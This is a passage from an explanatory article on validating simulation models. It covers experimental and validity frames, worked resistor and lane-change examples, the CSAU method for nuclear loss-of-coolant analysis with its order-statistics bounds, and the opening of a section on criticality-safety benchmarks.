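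Suppose every car at the toll booth takes exactly 10 seconds. A detailed model lists the number plates in the queue and the seconds left for the car at the window. A simpler model keeps the seconds but replaces the list with a count, which goes up by one when a car joins and down by one when a car leaves. The two models give the same queue length at every moment, so they also give the same mean wait. Only a frame that identifies individual cars, perhaps to refund drivers who waited too long, would need the plates.

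If lorries take 30 seconds each, a queue of three lorries takes three times as long to clear as a queue of three cars, although both correspond to a count of three. The correspondence no longer holds at the next step, so the simpler model must at least record which vehicles are lorries and in what order they stand.

The same idea applies to simulators. Proving a homomorphism between a simulator and a model shows that the simulator reproduces the model's behaviour. Zeigler and Sarjoughian concede that such proofs are difficult or impossible for large, complex systems, where developers must rely on extensive testing. Even then, the correspondence helps developers choose which combinations of inputs and states to test.

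A homomorphism shows that a simple model agrees with a detailed one, not that it agrees with the system. One of Zeigler's tests for the mites treats the detailed model's output as "ground truth" and checks whether a simpler model reproduces its totals. If the detailed model is wrong about mites, the simpler one can pass this test and be wrong too. Only a separate test addresses validity, by comparing another of the models with historical records, such as how long the populations lasted before extinction.

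### Later versions of the frame

Later work has mostly tried to make frames explicit enough for software to handle. Daum and Sargent (2001), in *Experimental frames in a modern modeling and simulation system*, discussed the properties a modern frame should have and built frames into HiMASS-j, a prototype simulation system in Java. Traoré and Muzy (2006), in *Capturing the dual relationship between simulation models and their context*, gave frames their own hierarchy of specifications and applied it to fire spread. They wanted to make explicit the objectives, assumptions and constraints that usually stay hidden between a model and its context. *Simulation validation using the compatibility between Simulation Model and Experimental Frame* describes both the frame and the model as automata, so that software can detect incompatibilities between them and measure their severity.

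*The experiment model and validity frame in M&S* (Denil, Klikovits and colleagues, 2017) makes the content of a frame depend on the activity it supports. Someone calibrating the toll bridge model needs measured waits and a list of the parameters they may adjust. Someone reusing the model on another bridge needs to know which features of the first bridge the results depended on, such as the mix of cars and lorries. A frame written for the original study could easily omit the information needed for either task.

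Zeigler's 2026 method starts from the questions of the people who will use the results. Each question leads to a frame, and each frame leads to the simplest model that can answer the question. A farmer with a mite outbreak might first ask how serious it is across the orchard, then where the worst trees are, then which treatment works best. The same frames are used to test the orchard's digital twin, including when an operator tests it after the orchard has drifted from its predictions. Zeigler uses the orchard to illustrate the method, not to test it, and leaves automatically deriving frames and formally checking whether they apply to a model for future research.

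Frames become harder to write when the person using the model also changes the system. If the bridge operator publishes the worst hour, some drivers will travel earlier, and the hourly counts in the frame will no longer describe the traffic. Bonté and colleagues address this problem in animal epidemics, where authorities restrict animal movements based on their model's predictions. The researchers put the epidemic, the authorities and the authorities' model in one larger simulation to study how using the model affects losses from the disease.

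### What the frame leaves to experiment

An experimental frame specifies the question and the conditions, but it gives no evidence that any model answers the question well. That evidence has to come from comparing the model with the system, and matching results can raise confidence in the model but not prove it valid.

A mismatch is more informative, and the modeller need not discard the model. In an example from Vangheluwe, a model states that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius. Many experiments confirm this, but it fails in a closed pot or on a mountain. The modeller can then restrict the frame to a constant pressure of one atmosphere, or extend the model to include pressure. The bridge operator has the same choice after measuring a 15-second wait in the worst hour. Keeping the simple model for daily averages requires no new measurements, since the existing ones already support that use.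 The operator could use an hour-by-hour model for both questions, but would have to compare it with measured waits in each hour before relying on it for either.

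## How to find a validity frame by experiment

To find where a model is valid, engineers run the same experiment on the model and on the real system under various conditions and note where the results agree closely enough. The outcome is a validity frame, the set of experimental frames in which the model can be used in place of the system, together with the evidence and procedures behind it. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024), a paper on automated driving, uses the term "validity domain" for much the same thing.

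*Exploring Validity Frames in Practice* (Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) is a guide to building a validity frame. Its example is an electrical resistor, a component that limits current and turns electrical energy into heat.

### What to measure and what to vary

The first step is to choose the properties of interest. For the resistor, this is the relation between the voltage across it and the current through it. The second step is to list the influencing factors. Van Mierlo and colleagues consider the ambient temperature and the frequency and amplitude of the electrical signal. They compare four models of the same component:

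- **Ohm's law.** Voltage equals current times resistance. The resistance is nominally 250 ohms, with a correction for ambient temperature.
- **Self-heating.** This model adds the warming of the resistor by its own current.
- **High frequency.** This one adds the slight capacitance and inductance that a real resistor has.
- **Combined.** This includes both effects.

Comparing models in this way is a good way to find influencing factors, because each effect missing from the simplest model points to a condition in which that model might fail. For example, Ohm's law leaves out self-heating, so the experiment should include high voltages.

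An influencing factor can also be either present or absent, with no values in between. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (Biglari and Denil, 2023) studies a car that decides when to change lanes. The paper's simpler models assume that the other cars stay in their lanes, so these models are suitable only when no other driver is signalling. In the simulations, the car changes lanes when the car ahead is not signalling and stays in its lane when the car ahead is signalling.

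Choosing the right factor can reduce the number of experiments. Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, compared several popular vehicle models with a real vehicle and found that the models had serious errors beyond a specific lateral acceleration. On a steady bend, lateral acceleration is the speed squared divided by the radius, so a car going 20 metres per second around a 100-metre bend has about the same lateral acceleration as one going 28 metres per second around a 200-metre bend. If lateral acceleration determines the error, a single limit on lateral acceleration covers both bends.

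### Matching the real and simulated experiments

The third step is to design an experiment that can be run on both the system and the model. For Ohm's law, Van Mierlo and colleagues connected a resistor to a direct-current supply, held the surroundings at 50 degrees Celsius and measured the current at different voltages. They then simulated the same circuit at the same temperature, from 0 to 100 volts.

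The written experiment has to specify when to take the measurement. In one simulation at constant voltage, the current in the self-heating model falls as the resistor warms and settles slightly below 0.365 amperes, while Ohm's law gives a constant current slightly below 0.39 amperes. An experimenter who took a reading as soon as the power came on would miss most of this difference and set the voltage limit too high.

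Other details matter too, such as the simulation's solver settings. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues, 2023) adds the quality of the instruments, the laboratory's electrical grounding and any strong electromagnetic field nearby.

Engineers can also compare a simple model with a more detailed one instead of with the system. This is often cheaper, and it may be the only option while the system is still being designed. However, as with Zeigler's mite models, the comparison shows only that the two models agree.

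### Why the tolerance must be 0.001 amperes

The next steps are to choose a distance measure and a tolerance, run the experiments, and classify each tested condition as valid or invalid. Van Mierlo and colleagues use the difference between measured and simulated current as their distance measure. At 50 degrees, they find Ohm's law valid from 0 to 48.1 volts.

They give the tolerance as 0.1 amperes when they describe the method and as 0.001 amperes when they report the result. Only the second figure makes sense. At the 48.1-volt limit, a 250-ohm resistor carries about 0.19 amperes, so a tolerance of 0.1 amperes would allow an error of about half the current, while 0.001 amperes allows about 0.5 percent. Their plotted errors also stay below 0.018 amperes up to 100 volts, so the model would have passed every test at the larger tolerance.

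The smaller tolerance is still loose at low voltages. At 1 volt the current is only 0.004 amperes, so the model could be wrong by 25 percent and still pass. Below 0.25 volts, a model that predicted no current would pass. A relative tolerance would be better for someone interested in low voltages. The tolerance also determines how accurate the instruments have to be. An ammeter with an error of 1 percent could be wrong by 0.0019 amperes at 48.1 volts, which is nearly twice the tolerance.

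Van Mierlo and colleagues define the limit as the last voltage at which the model is within tolerance. Stopping at the first failure would be safer, because a model can go out of tolerance and come back within it by coincidence, as the Dittus-Boelter formula did for cooled water.

The limit of 48.1 volts applies only at 50 degrees. When the researchers repeated the experiment at other ambient temperatures, the limit changed, and they describe the relation as linear. A designer who needs one voltage limit for a range of temperatures can therefore use the lower of the limits at the two ends of the range, because a straight line is always lowest at one end.

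They also suggest recording how fast the error grows past the limit, because if it grows slowly, the model may still be usable slightly beyond the limit for purposes that are not safety-critical. If self-heating is the only cause of error, the temperature rise is proportional to the power, and so to the square of the voltage. The error in the current then grows roughly with the cube of the voltage. Exceeding the voltage limit by 10 percent would increase the error by about a third, but at 100 volts the error would be about nine times the tolerance.

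Random outputs need a statistical version of the tolerance. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) compares factory simulations with a reference model, using 100 runs of each. A simulation passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the relative difference in means lies entirely within ±5 percent for throughput and utilisation, or ±15 percent for waiting times and the average number of items waiting or in process. An interval from −2 to +8 percent would fail the 5 percent test, although it includes zero. This is stricter than requiring no significant difference, a test that a poor model can pass if there are too few runs to detect its error.

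### From tested points to a region

Tests cover only a finite number of conditions, so the next step is to infer a region of validity from the results. Mittal and colleagues measured a resistor's resistance at five temperatures and compared it with two models, one with constant resistance and one that adjusts resistance for temperature. They set the tolerance at 0.1 ohms, which they call naive and use only to demonstrate the method. The temperature-dependent model passed all five tests, while the constant-resistance model failed only at 180 degrees Celsius.

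They use these results to distinguish several kinds of frame:

| Frame | What it contains | For the constant-resistance model |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract validity frame | All conditions in which the model is valid, tested or not | Unknown |
| Concrete validity frame | Tested conditions in which the model passed | Four temperatures, the lowest 31 and the highest 144 degrees |
| Concrete invalidity frame | Tested conditions in which the model failed | 180 degrees |
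| Inferred validity frame | Conditions that someone concludes are valid, using the tests and knowledge of the subject | Every temperature from 31 to 144 degrees |

The abstract validity frame is the domain of validity, and the two concrete frames together make up the validation domain. After testing, users rely on the inferred frame as their best estimate of the abstract one.

The upper edge of the constant-resistance model's domain of validity is between 144 and 180 degrees. If there is only one edge in that gap, a test at 162 degrees would halve the uncertainty, and five tests chosen this way would reduce it to just over 1 degree. The failed test at 180 degrees provides the upper limit for this search, which is a good reason to record failed tests.

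The inferred frame depends on the assumption that the model is valid at every point between two valid points. Measurements alone cannot establish this. Malak and Paredis explain in *Validating Behavioral Models for Reuse* that proving a continuous relationship from finite data requires additional assumptions, such as smoothness. Smoothness alone is not enough here, because a smooth error curve can exceed the tolerance between two passing tests.

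Two passing tests show that the model is valid everywhere between them if the model's output minus the system's only rises or only falls over that range. The difference then stays between its values at the two tests, which are both within tolerance. This condition is plausible for the constant-resistance model if the real resistance changes steadily with temperature. It is less plausible for frequency, because a circuit can have a narrow resonance, and the model might fail there even if it passes tests on either side.

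If a failed test lies between two successful ones, the rule taken literally would put the failed condition inside the inferred frame. It should therefore connect only successful tests with no failed test between them.

### Using physical knowledge to save tests

Knowledge of physics can extend a result beyond the tested points. Cederbladh, Cleophas and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Reasoning for Early Decision-Making in Model-Based Systems Engineering*, apply this to the brakes of construction machines. At a fixed speed and on a given surface, a heavier machine or a steeper slope makes stopping harder. In their example, a 22,330-kilogram machine stops in time on a 6-degree slope, so they infer that any lighter machine on a gentler slope will too. A 15,220-kilogram machine fails on a 19-degree slope, so heavier machines on steeper slopes will also fail. Neither result shows whether a 20,000-kilogram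 machine would stop in time on a 12-degree slope.

With this reasoning, an engineer could classify all 100 combinations of ten masses and ten slopes with at most 19 tests. They would start with the lightest machine on the steepest slope. If it passes, it will also pass on every gentler slope, and the engineer moves on to the next mass. If it fails, every heavier machine will also fail on that slope, and the engineer moves on to the next gentler one.

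The braking tests show whether the machine stops, not whether a model of it is accurate. To infer a validity frame in the same way, an engineer would have to know that the model's error grows with mass and slope, which does not follow from the physics of braking. Suppose a model overestimates the stopping distance by 2 metres on flat ground and underestimates it by 2 metres on a 20-degree slope, with the error changing linearly in between. With a tolerance of 1 metre, the model is valid only between 5 and 15 degrees. An engineer who tested it at 12 degrees and assumed that the error was smaller on gentler slopes would wrongly accept it on flat ground.

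If the assumption is false, one test can misclassify a large region, and the mistake may go unnoticed because the method avoids testing there. It seems worth using a few of the saved tests to check the inferred region, especially far from the points already tested. A single failure in a region inferred to be safe would disprove the assumption, provided the measurement is sound.

Cederbladh and colleagues also suggest reusing a result when a new case is similar enough to an old one. In their example, they allow a mass difference of 0.5 percent but apply a result for 14,020 kilograms to a machine of 14,500 kilograms. These masses differ by 3.4 percent, so under their rule the result should not have been reused.

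### Judging a model by the decisions it leads to

Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, propose a different criterion. They count a simple model as valid wherever it leads to the same decision as a more detailed one, even if the outputs differ. If D is the procedure that turns a model's output into a decision, the simple model mₛ is valid under conditions x when

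D(mₛ(x)) = D(mₕ(x)),

where mₕ is the detailed model. For numerical decisions, such as how hard to brake, the two results only have to be within a tolerance of each other.

Binary search can find the edge of the valid region. The search starts with one condition where the decisions agree and another where they differ, then tests the midpoint. The midpoint replaces whichever end gave the same result, and the process repeats until the two ends are close enough. This works if there is only one edge between the starting points.

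The example is again a car changing lanes, this time on a three-lane highway with six other cars around it. The simple model predicts each car's position from its current speed and acceleration, assuming constant acceleration. The detailed model gives every car its own controller, so the cars respond to each other. For each surrounding car, the search first finds the relative positions at which both models lead to the same decision, then the speeds for each position, then the accelerations for each combination of position and speed.

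This takes many simulations. With 20 positions and 20 speeds, it would need 421 binary searches for each surrounding car, and every step of a search requires running both models. Biglari and Denil acknowledge that binary search does not scale well to many variables, and that a single case study may not be enough to generalise from.

A simpler lane-change problem shows how the two criteria differ. Suppose a car travels at a steady 25 metres per second and changes lanes if the predicted gap to the car in front after 10 seconds is less than 30 metres. The car in front also starts at 25 metres per second, slows by 1 metre per second every second for 5 seconds, then stays at 20. A detailed model correctly predicts that the car in front will travel 212.5 metres in 10 seconds. The constant-acceleration model, in which that car keeps slowing for the full 10 seconds, predicts 200 metres.

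The error is 12.5 metres whatever the initial gap between the cars, so with a tolerance of 5 metres on position, the simple model is invalid for every gap. But the two models lead to different decisions only when the initial gap is between 67.5 and 80 metres. Both lead to a lane change below that range, and neither does above it. A criterion based on closeness of output would reject the simple model in many situations where its error doesn't change the decision.

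The example also shows how binary search can fail. The two models lead to the same decision at 60 metres and at 90 metres but not at 70, so there are two edges. Biglari and Denil assume that for cars in front, the simple model is valid further away, so their search moves closer whenever the decisions agree. A search between 30 and 100 metres would begin at 65, where the decisions agree, and keep moving closer until it reached 30. It would then classify every gap from 30 to 100 metres as valid, including those where the decisions differ. A search between 30 and 200 metres would find the edge at 80. Testing a coarse grid of conditions first would make this mistake less likely.

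A region found by comparing decisions applies only to one decision-maker. If the car in the example required a gap of 40 metres instead of 30, the decisions would differ between 77.5 and 90 metres. The simple model would become valid at 70 metres and invalid at 85, even though neither model had changed. The position error of 12.5 metres would be the same under either rule, so recording it would still be useful.

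The more serious weakness is that the experiment compares one model with another, not with the real world. If the driver in front braked much harder than either model predicted, both models could lead the car to stay in its lane when it needed to change. Biglari and Denil reduce this risk by limiting the detailed model to the conditions in which it has been validated, but its remaining errors still affect the comparison. *Towards a probabilistic interpretation of validity for simulation models* addresses the related problem of when one model may replace another so that successful tests on the replacement still increase confidence in the real system.

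Closeness of output is the better default when others may reuse the model for purposes not yet known. Agreement between decisions makes more sense when the decision procedure is fixed and the detailed model is too slow to use. Where measurements of the real system exist, engineers could feed those into the decision procedure instead of the detailed model's output, so that the comparison wouldn't depend on a second model.

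### What to store

The last step is to store the results so other people can check and reuse them. *Validity Frame Concept as Effort-Cutting Technique within the Verification and Validation* (Van Acker, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) divides a stored frame into three parts. The first describes the model, including its inputs and outputs, the solver and step size, its measured accuracy and the supporting evidence. The second covers the model's scope and the context for using it. The third contains the procedures for running experiments, calibrating the model and assessing its validity.

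Part of such a frame can be machine-readable. One of their entries describes an output called "DistanceSignal", with a range of 0 to 100 metres. They allow ranges to come from either experiments or the user's experience, so the frame should record which. Otherwise, a later user might mistake an estimate for a tested limit.

Storing the measured differences is also better than storing only passes and failures. Mittal and colleagues link each tested condition to the model, the distance measure, the measured distance and the tolerance. If someone later needs the resistance to within 0.05 ohms instead of 0.1, they can reclassify the five existing tests without repeating them. They would still have to infer the region again, because a temperature that passed before might now fail.

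## Scaling from small experiments to a full reactor

Engineers can test a resistor under the conditions they care about, but they can't break a main cooling pipe in a working nuclear power plant to see how hot the fuel gets. Safety analysts instead calculate what would happen in such a loss-of-coolant accident with a large computer program, called a code. They test the code against experiments on smaller rigs, so they have to show separately that it also works at full size.

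In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid well above its normal boiling point. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water boils and escapes, a phase called blowdown. Emergency systems inject cold water, which refills the bottom of the reactor vessel and then rises through the hot core in the reflood phase. The main property of interest is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature reached by the metal tubes that contain the fuel. US rules limit it to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,204 degrees Celsius).

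### The 1988 rule change

From 1974, US rules prescribed pessimistic assumptions for calculating this temperature. For example, analysts had to assume 1.2 times the standard value for decay heat, the heat that fuel gives off after the reactor shuts down. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Levy and colleagues, 1988) cites an early study that removed several of these assumptions one at a time. The calculated peak during reflood fell by about 700 degrees Fahrenheit. Operators who could demonstrate a margin of that size might be able to run a plant at higher power or refuel it less often.

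In August 1988, the NRC approved a revised rule that allowed realistic ("best-estimate") calculations. Plant operators who used them had to quantify the uncertainty in the results and include it when comparing the results with the limits. NRC guidance describes the goal as a "high probability" of staying within the limits. Operators could still use the older, pessimistic method.

A group organised by the NRC developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) method to show that analysts could quantify the uncertainty. The full report, NUREG/CR-5249, followed in 1989.

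### The fourteen steps of CSAU

The method has three parts, which Boyack and colleagues call elements.

| Element | Step | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and code capabilities | 1. Specify the accident | The events to calculate and the safety quantities of interest |
| | 2. Choose the plant | The design to which the result will apply |
| | 3. Identify and rank phenomena | A ranking table |
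| | 4. Freeze the code | One fixed version for all later work |
| | 5. Collect the documentation | The source, data and accuracy of each formula in the code |
| | 6. Compare the code with the ranking table | A judgement on whether the code applies, and a list of gaps |
| Assessment and ranging of parameters | 7. Choose experiments | A set of tests covering the important phenomena and the gaps |
| | 8. Divide the plant into cells | A layout for both the plant and test calculations |
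| | 9. Compare the code with the tests | Its bias and scatter |
| | 10. Compare results at different sizes | The error due to scale |
| Sensitivity and uncertainty analyses | 11. Examine the plant's starting state | Ranges for quantities such as the condition of the fuel |
| | 12. Vary the uncertain inputs | Their effect on the calculated peak temperature |
| | 13. Combine the uncertainties and biases | A mean and a 95 percent value |
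| | 14. State the total uncertainty | An error band or a statement of confidence |

Steps 1 and 2 specify much of what an experimental frame would. The domain-of-validity statement has two parts: a judgement at step 6 that the code applies to this accident in this kind of plant, and a figure at step 14 for how far to trust the result. The figure applies only to one version of the code, because a later change could affect the calculations of the tests and of the plant differently.

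Step 8 of CSAU calls for the same cell layout in the calculations for the experiment and the reactor, because an error measured with one layout may not carry over to another. But Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues (2016), in *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling*, a state-of-the-art report for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, consider it impossible or impractical to keep the cells' proportions the same for facilities of different sizes.

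### Ranking the phenomena

Analysts don't have the resources to quantify the uncertainty of every process in an accident. At step 3, experts therefore list the processes and rank them by their effect on the safety quantity, producing a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT).

The CSAU group demonstrated its method on a large break in a Westinghouse plant with four cooling loops. Its experts began with more than forty phenomena and used a procedure called the analytical hierarchy process, which turns comparisons between pairs of items into weights. Six phenomena came out as important:

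- the flow through the break
- the heat stored in the fuel and the fuel's response
- the behaviour of the pumps when steam and water pass through them together
- steam binding, in which steam leaving the core holds back the water trying to enter it
- bypass, in which emergency water leaves through the break before reaching the core
- gas that does not condense, such as nitrogen from the emergency water tanks

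A ranking applies to one accident and often to only one phase of it. Steam binding, for example, matters only during reflood.

At step 6, the analysts check which models the code contains for each important phenomenon. A reactor code solves balance equations for mass, momentum and energy, but there are more unknowns than equations. Closure relations supply the missing information, and many are fitted formulas like the Dittus-Boelter correlation. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), a guide for the agency's reviewers, warns that closure relations often have a much narrower range of validity than the balance equations. Analysts therefore have to check the range of each important formula and whether it holds at the size of a plant.

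The group concluded that its code, TRAC-PF1/MOD1, could simulate the key processes, but found several gaps, including the lack of a model for nitrogen dissolved in the water. Under CSAU, analysts can still use a code with a gap like this if they can estimate the largest error it could cause and add that to the result.

### Why a small rig cannot match everything

A dimensionless group such as the Reynolds number compares two effects. If it has the same value in a rig and a plant, the balance between those effects is the same in both. The Froude number, Fr = V/√(gL), compares inertia with gravity, where V is the fluid's speed, L is a length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It helps engineers predict, for example, when a mixture of steam and water changes from one flow pattern to another.

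Suppose a rig is a quarter-scale copy of a plant and contains water at the same temperature and pressure. The Froude numbers match if the water moves at half the plant's speed, but the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times length, is then only an eighth of the plant's. To match the Reynolds number instead, the water would have to move four times as fast as in the plant, and the Froude number would be eight times too high. A different fluid could match both numbers if its ratio of viscosity to density were an eighth of water's, but it would also have to boil and condense like water.

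The remaining mismatch is a scaling distortion, and its importance depends on the plant's Reynolds number. If that number is 1,000,000, the rig's is 125,000. Pipe flow is turbulent at both values, but the smooth-pipe formula used with the Gnielinski correlation gives a friction factor 48 percent higher for the rig than for the plant. If the plant's Reynolds number is 16,000, the rig's is 2,000, and the flow in the rig's pipes would normally be laminar.

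An accident involves many more than two groups. Bestion and colleagues explain that the dominant phenomena can also change from one phase of the accident to the next, so a rig designed for one phase may represent another poorly. They add that it is hard to decide how much distortion is acceptable.

Most large rigs for whole-system tests use power-to-volume scaling. They keep the plant's full height and reduce its power and volume by the same factor, which preserves the timing of events and the effect of gravity. However, this makes the rig tall and thin. At 1/48 of the plant's volume, a full-height cylinder is only about a seventh as wide, so each litre of water touches about seven times as much wall. The walls then store and lose too much heat for the amount of water, and the rig cannot reproduce how water and steam spread around a wide vessel.

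### Separate-effect and integral tests

Separate-effect tests isolate one component or process under well-known conditions, sometimes at full size. Integral tests reproduce a whole accident in a scaled-down cooling system. The NRC requires both. Analysts use separate-effect tests to check individual physical models and find their uncertainty, and integral tests to check that the code correctly predicts interactions between components. They must also compare the code's predictions with measurements of every important variable, because errors can cancel and make the prediction for one variable look correct.

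Boyack and colleagues treat integral tests as supporting evidence. A code's temperature error in a small rig does not transfer directly to a plant, but a large error would be a sign that the analysts had missed something.

The bypass of emergency cooling water shows why full-size tests are so valuable. The water has to flow down the gap between the vessel wall and the core, but steam rising through the same gap can carry it out of the break. Researchers compared predictions from the TRAC code with tests at 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 scale and at UPTF, a full-scale German facility. The code predicted too much water reaching the bottom of the vessel at the smaller scales and too little at full scale, so analysts with data only from the small rigs would have corrected it in the wrong direction.

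When no full-size test is available, researchers can run the same accident on several rigs, which is called counterpart testing. Bestion and colleagues describe small-break tests on five rigs with volumes from 1/712 to 1/48 of a plant's. The overall results were similar, which they take as confirmation of the scaling laws used to design the rigs. This is good evidence that volume made little difference within that range. But all five rigs kept the plant's height, so they could share errors caused by being too narrow, and going from 1/48 to full size is still an extrapolation.

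### What the large-break demonstration found

For the blowdown peak, the CSAU group varied seven parameters: the concentration of power in the hottest fuel, the conductance of the gap between fuel and cladding, the fuel's conductivity, heat transfer from fuel to fluid, flow through the break, pump behaviour, and a temperature threshold for boiling at the fuel surface. They found no reason in the literature to prefer a particular distribution, so they treated all values within each parameter's range as equally likely.

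The analysts used 184 calculated peak temperatures, most of them from runs that changed two or more parameters at once. They fitted response surfaces, simple formulas that approximate the code's results, to these temperatures and sampled the surfaces 50,000 times. They used bounding calculations to estimate the errors not covered this way, and added these at the end as separate biases.

| Degrees Fahrenheit | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
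|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from sampling | 1,162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95th percentile from sampling | 1,447 | 1,399 | 1,336 |
| Separate biases | +110 | +84 | +236 |
| 95th percentile with biases | 1,557 | 1,483 | 1,572 |

The highest 95 percent value is 1,572 degrees Fahrenheit (856 degrees Celsius), which is 628 degrees Fahrenheit below the limit. The group did not evaluate cladding oxidation or hydrogen production, which have their own limits, because the cladding stayed too cool for those reactions to start.

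Sampling alone would have made blowdown look like the most dangerous phase. The second reflood peak is higher only because of the separate biases, and two defects in the code account for most of them. Correcting for a non-conservative implementation of a heat-transfer correlation added 160 degrees, and correcting for the code's poor treatment of steam binding added 106. The correction for bypass lowered the result by 34 degrees, as expected if the code delivers too little emergency water at full scale. Boyack and colleagues point out that better models could eliminate the two largest biases.

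### Why 59 runs are enough for a 95/95 bound

A response surface usually needs more runs as the number of parameters grows. A method based on order statistics, often named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, avoids this increase. The analyst runs the code n times, each time with a new, independent random draw of all the uncertain inputs, and takes the highest result.

Let T be the temperature that 95 percent of all such runs would stay below. Each run has a 0.95 chance of falling below T, so all n runs do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. The highest result is too low to be an upper bound on 95 percent of the runs only when this happens. The probability is 0.051 with 58 runs and 0.048 with 59. The highest of 59 results is therefore an upper bound on 95 percent of possible runs with at least 95 percent confidence, however many inputs the analyst varies.

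The 59-run rule applies to one output. For temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together, 80 runs are enough to bound the 95th percentile of each with 95 percent confidence that all three bounds hold, because 3 × 0.95⁸⁰ is just under 0.05. The highest of 59 results also varies a lot from one set of runs to the next. An analyst can reduce this variation by using the second-highest of 93 results, which gives the same guarantee. Running two sets of 59 and reporting the lower maximum would be a mistake, because it raises the chance that the bound is too low to about 9 percent.

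The 95 percent refers to runs of the code, not to real accidents, so the bound depends on the input distributions. Suppose the peak temperature rises steadily with one input, which the analyst varies by plus or minus 10 percent. If the input can really vary by plus or minus 20 percent, with all values equally likely, then in a quarter of real cases both the input and the peak temperature will be higher than in any of the runs.

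The bound also omits errors in the model's form. A code with no model for dissolved nitrogen leaves out its effect in all 59 runs, and adding more runs would not correct this. An analyst who uses order statistics still has to estimate such errors separately, as the CSAU group did with its biases.

### Relying on experts to rank phenomena

The main objection to CSAU is that it depends heavily on the ranking table. If the experts rank a phenomenon too low, the analysts may never quantify its uncertainty or vary it in the plant calculations, and the final percentage will look just as precise as if they had.

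Analysts can check the ranking with sensitivity calculations, in which they vary a low-ranked process in the code and see whether the peak temperature changes much. This is useful, but it can only test processes that the code contains and represents reasonably well.

Another reply is to calculate the ranking. Hierarchical Two-Tiered Scaling, one of the methods that Bestion and colleagues review, starts from the balance equations and divides the system's response time by the time each process takes to have a substantial effect. If the system responds in 20 seconds, a process that takes 1,000 seconds gets a ratio of 0.02, while one that takes 10 seconds gets a ratio of 2. A related method, Fractional Scaling Analysis, ranks components and processes by their effect on quantities such as pressure and can also estimate distortions. These methods make a ranking easier to check, but they cannot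 rank a process that is missing from the equations.

Pourgol-Mohammad, Mosleh and Modarres (2007), in *Integrated Methodology for Thermal-Hydraulics Code Uncertainty Analysis*, rank each phenomenon by its uncertainty as well as its importance. They then use data from integral tests to revise the calculated result, partly to account for sources of uncertainty that the ranking missed or screened out. This seems the best of the replies, because a physical rig can reveal a phenomenon that no expert listed. It works only if the rig is similar enough to the plant for the phenomenon to occur in both.

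### Regulatory Guide 1.203 and new reactor designs

In 2005, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.203, which extends the approach from assessing a finished code to developing an evaluation model. An evaluation model includes one or more codes and the inputs, assumptions and procedures for using them. The process has twenty steps in four elements: setting the requirements, assembling the test data, developing the model and judging whether it is adequate. The ranking table is step 4. According to a Federal Register notice (2006), the guide is for developers, while the review guide covers the same material for NRC staff.

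The review guide requires reviewers to confirm either that the code stops with an error message when a required input is missing or out of range, or that an independent person checks the inputs.

During drafting, industry representatives complained about the burden of the full process, particularly for small changes to approved methods. The NRC responded by adding a graded approach, which lets developers do less for simpler cases. Collecting the evidence can also be laborious. Gosdin (2025), who presents software for the process in *The Digital Implementation of the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process*, notes that old experimental data often come from scattered sources in various formats.

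Developers of new reactors are using the guide even when their designs have little in common with the plant in the CSAU demonstration. In April 2025, the NRC accepted TerraPower's method for analysing certain accidents in Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor. The NRC's evaluation, published with the method (TerraPower, 2025), found that the company had fully addressed only 8 of the 20 steps and had described an approach for the rest. The NRC attached limitations and conditions to cover the unfinished work. Because the NRC was partly judging a plan, anyone who cites its acceptance as evidence of validity needs to check which conditions TerraPower has since met. The NRC has also accepted a second TerraPower method with limitations and conditions.

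NuScale's loss-of-coolant model for the NPM-20, a small reactor in which water circulates without pumps, has an unusually clear limit. According to a draft of the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the model does not apply if the water level falls below the top of the fuel. It does not model cladding that swells, bursts or oxidizes, so NuScale would have to add those effects and seek a new review before using the model in that case. The reactor's thermal power is 250 megawatts, up from 160 in an earlier design. NuScale followed Regulatory Guide 1.203 but chose the older option of pessimistic assumptions over a best-estimate calculation. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists a later revision of the model as approved, issued on 16 May 2025.

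An analyst can check this limit in every calculation against the predicted water level. But that prediction comes from the same model, so if the model overestimates the level, the analyst may not notice that the real reactor would have crossed the limit. Accuracy in the predicted level therefore matters most when the water is only slightly above the fuel.

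## Choosing benchmark experiments for criticality safety

Fissile material outside a reactor, such as uranium solution in a processing plant or used fuel in a storage pool, must never sustain a chain reaction. Criticality safety analysts usually have to show by calculation that it won't. Researchers have done thousands of laboratory experiments with fissile material, so analysts have far more data for testing their codes than people who study reactor accidents do, but they must decide which experiments resemble the case at hand.

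The property of interest is the effective multiplication factor (k-effective, or simply k), which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. When k is 1, the system is critical and the chain reaction continues at a steady rate. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In a critical experiment, researchers adjust an assembly, for example by adding fuel or moving two pieces closer together, until k is almost exactly 1. An analyst can then model the assembly and see how far the code's answer is from the true value. Benchmarks are critical experiments that independent reviewers have checked and that are described in enough detail for others to model.

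The main guide to choosing benchmark experiments is the NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (NUREG/CR-7311, April 2025), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared. It builds on the NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (NUREG/CR-6698, 2001). The formal requirements are in ANSI/ANS-8.24, an American standard that the NRC endorses with exceptions.

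### From bias to a limit

For each experiment, the analyst divides the calculated k by the experimental k. The bias, β, is the average of these ratios minus 1. A negative bias means that the code tends to calculate too low a k, which is the dangerous direction. The upper subcritical limit (USL) is the highest calculated k that an analyst may accept as subcritical:

USL = 1 + β − σ − M_A − M_D

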